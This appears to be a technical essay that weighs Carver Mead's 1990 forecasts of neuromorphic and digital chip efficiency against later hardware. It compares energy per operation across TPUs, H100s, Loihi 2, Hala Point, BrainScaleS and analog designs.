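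In Mead's 1990 breakdown, an operation used 10⁻⁷ J and switched 10,000 transistors, so each switch used 10⁻¹¹ J, including its wiring. By the same estimate, the H100 switches about 7,400 transistors for each 8-bit operation. Digital chips still use thousands of transistors for a single step, which was Mead's main complaint about them, but he did not foresee that each switch would use 200,000 times less energy.

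### Shorter trips for the data

General-purpose processors achieved only part of this saving because their designers used the extra transistors to make each core more complex. In his 2022 retrospective, Mead quotes an estimate that a modern core uses about a million transistors for floating-point arithmetic alone. He also thought most of the energy still went into moving data around the chip.

Figures that Ho and colleagues collected show how large that second loss can be. One 16-bit arithmetic operation uses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ J. Sending one bit across the chip uses four times as much, and reading one bit from a separate memory chip uses about 5 × 10⁻¹² J. Fetching a 16-bit number from that memory therefore takes around 500 times the energy of doing arithmetic on it.

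Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) avoids most of these trips. Google started the project in 2013, after projecting that its data centres would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip's core as a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running total. The chip first loads a weight into every unit. Input values then enter from the left, and each unit uses a value and passes it to its neighbour, so one read from memory serves 256 multiplications. Engineers call this a systolic array. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip. The TPU performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as the CPUs and GPUs of its day.

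Mead had said in 1990 that both digital and analog designers could make this saving. He later called the TPU "a beautiful example of minimizing data movement", and wrote that digital chips built for local computation had cut power by factors of 10 to 1,000.

The second saving came from using fewer bits. Neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers, and Jouppi and colleagues report that an 8-bit integer multiplication uses a sixth of the energy of a 16-bit floating-point one. A simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its energy use grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, and going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the energy by a factor of about 16.

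*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) separates the effect of lower precision from other improvements in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. At a constant 16 bits, the energy per operation fell from 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ J in 2016 to 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ J in 2024, a factor of 32. The trend was a fall of about 31% a year at 16 bits and 42% a year at the lowest precision each chip supports. Over eight years, the faster rate reduces energy per operation by a further factor of four.

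Google's chips improved at a similar pace. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report that performance per watt rose about 30-fold between the TPUs of 2017 and 2025. Halving the number of bits contributed a factor of two. Manufacturing probably contributed a factor of less than nine. SemiWiki got less than nine by multiplying the power savings that the chipmaker TSMC announced for each generation from 28 nanometres to 2, which is a longer span than the TPUs cover. Design accounts for the rest. The performance-per-watt figures are peak speeds divided by rated power, so the gains in everyday use may differ.

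An estimate in Mead's retrospective is evidence against his old limit. For comparison with an analog design, he estimated the energy a digital chip would need to run a network of 10¹² weights, using published figures for a 16-nanometre process and assuming that all the weights fit on the chip. He got 0.05 J for each pass through the network, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ J for each multiplication and addition, which is 20,000 times less than the minimum he gave in 1990. Keeping the weights on separate memory chips would use 10 to 100 times more power.

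### How much further digital chips could go

Ho and colleagues estimated the new limit by adding up the energy for transistors and wires:

energy per operation = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per unit length × voltage²)

"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule for the maximum efficiency, about 200 times better than the H100 after adjusting for precision. That is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ J per operation, within a factor of about two of Mead's figure for the brain. The estimate rests on wide ranges. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch at a time, and the paper assumes 30 to 3,000 switches per operation to allow for control circuits and other overheads. It uses similarly wide ranges for the other quantities.

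The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. The wires are the hardest part to improve, and their capacitance per centimetre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. In *Solid-state transcapacitor*, Mathuriya, Kotlyar and colleagues (2026) argue that wires in and leading to memory use most of the energy in AI computing, and that engineers can't reduce this energy much because of the voltage that transistors need. They therefore propose a different kind of switch. Mead's account of where the energy goes has held up better than the limit he expected digital chips to reach.

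### The case that Mead was right

Stanford's Brains in Silicon laboratory, by contrast, says on its web page that Mead "predicted correctly" that a computer instruction would today still use ten million times as much energy as a synaptic activation. By the laboratory's figures, a computer that executed one instruction for every synaptic activation in the brain would draw a hundred megawatts.

The ordinary server processor that Google compared with its first TPU in 2015 had 18 cores running at 2.3 billion cycles a second on 145 W, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ J per core per cycle. At one instruction per cycle, that is 35 million times Mead's figure for a synaptic operation. A core that completes three or four instructions per cycle would use close to ten million times Mead's figure for each one. Twenty-five years after the forecast, general-purpose instructions had only just come down to the energy that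 Mead thought was the minimum. They have probably fallen below it since. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of computing efficiency every 2.7 years after 2000, and at that rate an instruction would use about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ J in 2026, two million times Mead's figure for the brain.

But the same 2015 processor could perform 2.6 × 10¹² 8-bit operations a second, because one instruction can act on dozens of numbers at once. Counted that way, it used 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ J per operation, and the gap was a factor of 560,000. The table below shows the results of other choices. The last column uses the middle estimate from the previous section, in which a brain running on 20 W performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second.

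| What counts as the computer's operation | Energy | Multiple of Mead's brain figure (10⁻¹⁶ J) | Multiple of the revised figure (2 × 10⁻¹³ J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle of a server processor core, 2015 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ J | 35,000,000 | 18,000 |
| 8-bit operation on the same processor, peak speed | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ J | 560,000 | 280 |
| Reading a 4-bit weight from memory to use it once | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ J | 200,000 | 100 |
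| 64-bit operation on a whole supercomputer, measured speed, 2023 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ J | 150,000 | 75 |
| 8-bit operation on an H100, peak speed | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ J | 3,500 | 1.8 |
| 4-bit operation in a whole Rubin data centre, peak speed | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 700 | 0.4 |

Mead wanted to know how much power a digital machine would need to process information at the brain's rate. An arithmetic operation is a better unit for that estimate than an instruction, because an artificial network represents a synapse with one multiplication and one addition, and nobody building such a machine would use a general-purpose instruction for each operation. His 10-megawatt conclusion therefore fails, even though his per-instruction forecast was close.

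Counting the whole machine's power instead of the chip's now makes much less difference than Mead expected. The servers that Google tested in 2015 had a rated power only 1.5 to 3 times that of the processors or accelerators in them. The gap between peak and achieved speed can be larger. One of Google's language networks used each byte of weights for only 64 multiplications, while the first TPU needed about 1,350 per byte to run at full speed, so the chip could reach at most 5% of its peak. It drew 28 W when idle and 40 W when busy, so each operation could use up to twenty times as much energy as at full speed.

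Even complete machines, at their measured speeds, have used less energy per operation than Mead's minimum for the chip alone. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) tracks the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency on a standard test in 64-bit arithmetic. The best machine of late 2013 used 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ J per operation, a fifth of Mead's minimum, and the best of 2023 used 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ J.

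The revised brain figure closes most of the remaining gap, and in the last row the data centre uses less energy than the brain for the same work. That result depends on counting each pulse as one arithmetic operation. Chipmakers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations per pulse. At 100, the H100 would use 180 times as much energy as the brain for the same work, and the Rubin data centre about 36 times as much.

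The best remaining argument for Mead's side is about memory. Accelerators reach their peak speed by applying each weight to many inputs at once, often from different users. A brain has one stream of experience, and each pulse at a synapse uses that synapse's strength once. A digital machine that fetched a 4-bit weight from memory for every pulse would use 2 × 10⁻¹¹ J per fetch, or 200 kilowatts at Mead's rate of 10¹⁶ pulses a second and 2 kilowatts at the revised rate of 10¹⁴. Storing 10¹⁴ of these weights would also take 50 terabytes, the memory of about 230 Maia 200 chips, whose combined power rating is more than 170 kilowatts.

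## Whether neuromorphic hardware delivered the gains

Mead expected adaptive analog chips to need 10,000 times less power than comparable digital ones. Neuromorphic chips have since used a hundred or even a thousand times less energy than ordinary processors on some small tasks. On language models, the comparison depends on how much work the ordinary processor can do at once, and sometimes the ordinary processor uses less energy. The largest neuromorphic systems are digital, so they don't use the device physics that Mead thought would provide most of the gain.

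### Analog circuits after the silicon retina

Mead's approach has lasted best in sensors. The silicon retina led to the event camera, or dynamic vision sensor. Each pixel in the camera works independently and sends a signal only when the light falling on it changes by a set amount. A still scene produces almost no data, and the camera can report movement without waiting for the next frame.

Tobi Delbruck, who took his doctorate at Caltech in 1993 and helped develop these cameras, now thinks the field followed biology too closely. He wrote in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of a 2025 workshop, that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back". Digital circuits kept shrinking, and engineers could design and manufacture very complex ones. He still sees a use for mixed analog and digital circuits next to the sensor.

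Floating-gate circuits also made progress, but in small arrays. Mead cites a programmable array from 2011 that used 1,000 times less energy and 100 times less silicon than the best digital solution of its day. The silicon saving matches his 1990 prediction, while the energy saving is a tenth of what he predicted. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* (Hasler and Marr, 2013) reports that the voltage on a floating gate typically drifts by only 1 to 100 microvolts in ten years.

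Researchers mostly used larger analog systems to study the brain. Stanford's Neurogrid, a board of 16 chips, simulated a million neurons in real time on about three watts. Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS systems also model networks of neurons, using analog circuits for the neurons and digital links to carry the pulses between them.

IBM's HERMES, a research chip from 2023, is closer to the neural-network hardware Mead later proposed. It multiplies and adds like a floating-gate array, but stores each weight in a material whose electrical resistance depends on how crystalline it is.

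### Digital chips that skip idle neurons

Most of the largest neuromorphic systems simulate their neurons digitally. A spiking neuron adds up the weighted pulses it receives, while the total gradually leaks away. When the total crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse and resets. These systems' chips keep the weights in memory beside the circuits that use them, and do little work for neurons that receive no pulses.

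SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, runs such neurons as software on many small ARM processor cores. IBM designed TrueNorth (2014) for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that aimed to build a computer organised like a mammal's brain. Intel's Loihi 2 (2021) lets users program the neurons' behaviour, and its pulses can carry numbers as well as on-off signals.

In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, which puts 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. It has 1.15 billion neurons, about as many as an owl. Sandia National Laboratories received it for research on problems in physics and computer science.

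*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) collects figures for most of these chips. The energies below are power divided by speed, and the Hala Point row uses Intel's own numbers.

| System | Circuits | Size | Power | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, 2014 | digital | 1 million neurons, 256 million synapses | 0.065 W | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² J (synaptic) |
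| SpiNNaker2, 2019 | digital | 8.8 mm² chip | 0.72 W | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ J (arithmetic) |
| Loihi 2, 2021 | digital | about 1 million neurons, 120 million synapses | 2.3 W | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ J (arithmetic, headline figure) |
| BrainScaleS-2, 2022 | analog neurons, digital pulses | 32 mm² chip | 5.6 W | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ J |
| HERMES, 2023 | analog weights | 64 cores | 6.5 W | 1 to 4 × 10⁻¹³ J (arithmetic) |
| Hala Point, 2024 | digital | 1.15 billion neurons, 128 billion synapses | up to 2,600 W | about 7 × 10⁻¹² J (synaptic) |

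TrueNorth used 25,000 times as much energy per synaptic operation as Mead's figure for the brain, but only about 12 times as much as the revised figure of 2 × 10⁻¹³ J. Hala Point consists of Loihi 2 chips, but the two rows for Intel's hardware differ by a factor of 100 because they count different things.

Intel's headline efficiency for Hala Point is 15 trillion operations a second per watt, the same as the figure for Loihi 2 in the table. According to the small print, Intel removed nine-tenths of the network's weights for the test, fed it random noise, and had only 10% of the neurons active at a time. A chip that skips zeros would then perform about 1% of the full network's operations. The headline figure appears to count the skipped operations too, because Hala Point can perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by the same measure but processes only 380 trillion synapses a second.

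Dividing Hala Point's maximum power by the lower rate gives about 7 × 10⁻¹² J per synaptic operation. An H100 GPU running at full speed uses a tenth of that for a multiplication and an addition. Hala Point therefore uses less energy than a fully occupied GPU only if it can skip more than about nine in ten operations.

### The wafer prediction

Mead expected adaptive analog wafers by 2000 to 2010, each performing 10¹³ operations a second on a few hundred milliwatts. In 2013 Hasler and Marr still described the field's large systems, including a forerunner of BrainScaleS, as its first serious attempts at that scale.

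The closest match to Mead's forecast is BrainScaleS-1, described in *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (Schmidt, Montes and colleagues, 2023). It uses an uncut 20-centimetre wafer with 384 chips, about 200,000 neuron circuits and 40 million synapses. An extra layer of metal adds around 160,000 connections across the chip borders. The analog circuits run about 10,000 times faster than real neurons. If each synapse received ten pulses a second in biological time, Mead's figure for the brain, the wafer would process 4 × 10¹² pulses a second, provided its digital links could carry that many. That is close to the speed he predicted.

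BrainScaleS-1 uses much more power than Mead predicted. The wafer's two main supplies can deliver up to 200 amps each at 1.8 volts, or 720 W together, though the wafer may draw less. The 48 communication boards have a separate supply. At 720 W, each synaptic operation would use 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ J, about 6,000 times what Mead's forecast implies. He had assumed circuits that work at very low voltages and currents, while BrainScaleS-1 drives its transistors harder to run faster.

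The wafer works despite its faults, as Mead said an analog wafer would, but it doesn't learn to ignore them. Software tests the memory on every chip, records the faulty parts in a database and leaves them out of experiments. On one wafer it excluded 0.7% of the synapses. Another program measures how each neuron responds and stores corrections for the differences between transistors. The Heidelberg group kept these settings on floating gates, but rewriting a gate gave a slightly different value each time. For the next generation, the group moved some settings to digital memory.

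A digital wafer has gone much further commercially, despite the heat and defects that Mead thought would rule it out. The American company Cerebras sells a wafer-scale processor for neural networks that measures 21.5 centimetres on a side. Its cores communicate by messages, which can be routed around faulty areas. The version Mead described in 2022 dissipated 20 kilowatts and needed water cooling. That is tens of thousands of times the power he had forecast for a wafer, and 200 times the 100 watts he had called a major packaging problem.

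### Small tasks with little activity

Neuromorphic chips seem to work best on small problems in which few neurons are active and the answer must come quickly. Intel reports that Loihi systems have used 100 times less energy than conventional processors on some inference and optimisation tasks, at up to 50 times the speed. In robotics, Katti and colleagues mention demonstrations of a Loihi chip that controlled an insect-sized drone from camera input and a SpiNNaker system that recognised routes through vegetation using a method modelled on ants.

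*All On-Board* (2026) describes a Loihi 2 chip that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, with both the learning and the simulation running on the chip. Compared with a CPU, it drew 600 times less power during training and updated its weights 2.8 times faster, making it more than 1,000 times as energy-efficient at the same success rate. The power comparison seems to leave out the 1.56 W drawn by Loihi 2's built-in conventional processor cores, since a CPU drawing 600 times as much as those cores alone would need 936 W.

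Another large gain came from simulating the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) compares Loihi 2 with NEURON, a standard program for modeling nerve cells in detail, running on one of Nvidia's small Jetson computers. Loihi 2 was 514 times faster on the smallest version of the network and 1,211 times faster on the full one, where it also used about 2,200 times less energy. Its running time and energy use hardly rose as the network grew, because its cores work in parallel. But NEURON is a general-purpose simulator, and a program written specifically for the Jetson's GPU might have narrowed the gap.

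The advantage is smaller when both chips run the same algorithm and the baseline is a well-programmed GPU. Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke (2026), in *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2*, tested a method that represents an image as a combination of a few simple patterns. Each neuron stands for one pattern at one place and suppresses its neighbours, so most neurons end up silent, which should suit a neuromorphic chip such as Loihi 2. Across the settings for which the paper gives absolute figures, Loihi 2 used 4 to 89 times less energy than an Nvidia RTX A6000 GPU but took 2 to 55 times longer. Its images were often less accurate, probably because it calculates with less precise numbers. The energy figures leave out each chip's idle power, which matters more for the slower chip.

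Neuromorphic hardware may sometimes have no energy advantage. *Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* (2025) estimates that spotting faults in metal 3D printing from sensor readings takes 0.6 microjoules per decision on a GPU, 0.82 on Loihi and 22 on SpiNNaker2. These estimates come from multiplying operation counts by published energies per operation, so they are weaker evidence than the measured results.

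### Large neural networks

Sending on-off pulses saves arithmetic, because the receiving neuron only has to add a weight instead of multiplying by it. *STEP* (2025), which compares spiking versions of the transformer (the design behind most language models), puts an addition at 0.9 picojoules (10⁻¹² J) and a multiplication with addition at 4.6. But reading one bit from a 16-megabyte cache takes 3.1 picojoules, nearly as much as the 3.7 saved by avoiding the multiplication. A spiking network also has to update its neurons over several time steps. In *STEP*'s energy model, the spiking transformer uses slightly less energy for computing than an ordinary one with low-precision numbers, but more once memory is included. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024) concludes that any saving in data movement depends on how well the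 hardware exploits inactivity.

The most informative test on a language model is by Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. They adapted a model with 370 million weights. Nearly all the weights can take only three values, so additions replace most multiplications. The table gives the energy each chip uses per token (a word or part of a word) when it handles one text at a time. The ranges cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens.

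| Model and chip | Energy per token when writing | Energy per token when reading |
|---|---|---|
| 370-million-weight model, Loihi 2 (estimated) | 0.41 J | 0.0037 J |
| Same model, H100 | 9.8 to 10.1 J | 0.0009 to 0.0061 J |
| Qwen, 500 million weights, Jetson Orin Nano | 0.79 to 1.2 J | 0.0044 to 0.018 J |

When writing, Loihi 2 used about a twenty-fifth as much energy as the H100 and about half as much as the small Jetson, and it was nearly three times as fast as either. However, the H100 used a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2 when reading the longest texts. A model has to write its tokens one after another, so the H100 fetches all the weights for each one. When reading, the H100 can apply each weight to thousands of tokens at once. Data centres get a similar benefit when writing by serving many users together, so Loihi 2's advantage is most useful in a device with a single user.

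The comparison with Qwen is also uneven. Qwen averaged 51% on six language tests, and the model on Loihi 2 averaged 40%. Abreu and colleagues think better training could close much of that gap. The GPUs used 16-bit numbers, while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights. The Loihi 2 figures are preliminary estimates, and Abreu and colleagues expected to improve them.

Neuromorphic systems are hard to scale up because their weights have to fit on the chips. The chips mostly use SRAM, a fast memory made of transistors that can sit beside the computing circuits. Fellous and colleagues report that SRAM costs more than 20 times as much per bit as the DRAM in ordinary computers, and that this has limited the chips to small recognition tasks. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses, at the low end of estimates for the brain, would take about 780 Hala Points with a combined maximum power of 2 megawatts. It would take 230 Maia 200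 accelerators to store the same number of 4-bit weights, and their combined power rating is about a twelfth as high. The Hala Points would draw less than their maximum if few neurons were active, but storing a network on them would still be very expensive.

### Why accelerators kept the market

Designers of digital accelerators adopted the part of Mead's argument they could use, which was to keep data close to the arithmetic. This reduced the advantage of neuromorphic chips. Meanwhile, the methods for training neural networks developed on GPUs. The standard method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. This is awkward with spiking neurons, because a small change usually has no effect on whether a neuron fires but occasionally switches it between firing and not firing. Most neuromorphic processors therefore run networks already trained on a GPU.

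Software reinforces the lead of GPUs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the largest practical barrier to every alternative, since none has tools as mature as Nvidia's CUDA. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026) attributes the slow adoption of neuromorphic chips partly to their differences from one another and from conventional computers. Jason Eshraghian, who worked on the Loihi 2 language model, argues in the workshop report that promising ideas from neuroscience get lost because they don't run well on GPUs. If he is right, the results so far understate what different hardware could do.

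Some companies sell neuromorphic products, mostly for small devices. SpiNNcloud Systems sells SpiNNaker2, and BrainChip's *Sequora IP* is a processor design that other chipmakers can license for processing sensor data and running generative AI without a network connection. Innatera, the subject of Electronic Design's podcast episode *Is Neuromorphic Computing the Way for AI?* (2026), makes neuromorphic microcontrollers for sensors. TrueNorth has reached end of life, and Intel described Hala Point as a research prototype. Katti and colleagues think neuromorphic chips are unlikely to join GPUs in data-centre racks soon.

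Intel is still considering neuromorphic hardware. Peddie reported in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (December 2026) that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one. Tan's benchmark is the brain's power consumption of 20 W.

### The case for analog inference

Supporters can reasonably say that nobody has yet built the analog machine Mead had in mind. Hasler and Marr argued in 2013 that analog circuits with 10-nanometre features could match the brain's efficiency if they kept communication local and activity low. In 2022 Mead made a more specific estimate for inference (running a trained network). He used the same network of 10¹² weights as in his digital estimate, arranged as 400 layers of 50,000 neurons, with each layer fully connected to the next. The digital chip, at 0.05 J per pass, would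 use 1.5 W to run 30 passes a second.

In the analog version, one floating-gate transistor holds each weight. Mead assumed that each would fit in a square 30 nanometres across, as in modern flash memory. A layer would then measure 1.5 millimetres on a side, and all 400 would fit on a chip of 30 by 30 millimetres. The chip would use most of its energy in the circuits between layers, which turn the summed currents into voltages for the next layer. It has only 20 million of these circuits, one per neuron, while the digital chip uses energy on each of its 10¹² weights. Mead assumed that each circuit would use as much energy as a digital multiplication and addition, plus the energy to drive a wire across the array. He concluded that the chip could use 10,000 times less power than the digital one. That would be about 150 microwatts, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ J per weight, a twentieth of his 1990 figure for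 a synapse in the brain.

Mead listed several risks. Because of noise, the chip would have to restore its signals every few layers, and nobody knows how much that would limit a deep network. Manufacturers have tuned their processes for digital circuits, and changing them for analog would be a large job. Smaller transistors hold fewer electrons, so differences between transistors matter more. Loading a network is slow because a machine has to read and adjust each weight repeatedly until it is right. Updating the chip after sale would need similar equipment, and possibly more power than a low-power device can supply. He thought the effort might be worthwhile where power matters most. He also sketched an analog chip that could train itself, but called it speculative and said it would need major inventions.

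At its lower precision, IBM's HERMES chip uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ J for a multiplication and an addition, 40,000 times Mead's estimate. At its higher precision, it uses slightly more energy per operation than an H100, though IBM made it with an older manufacturing process. Katti and colleagues attribute its limits mainly to variation between memory cells and to how few weights fit on the chip. Converting signals between analog and digital form also takes energy, which Mead's estimate doesn't count separately. His estimate also assumes much denser storage than HERMES has.
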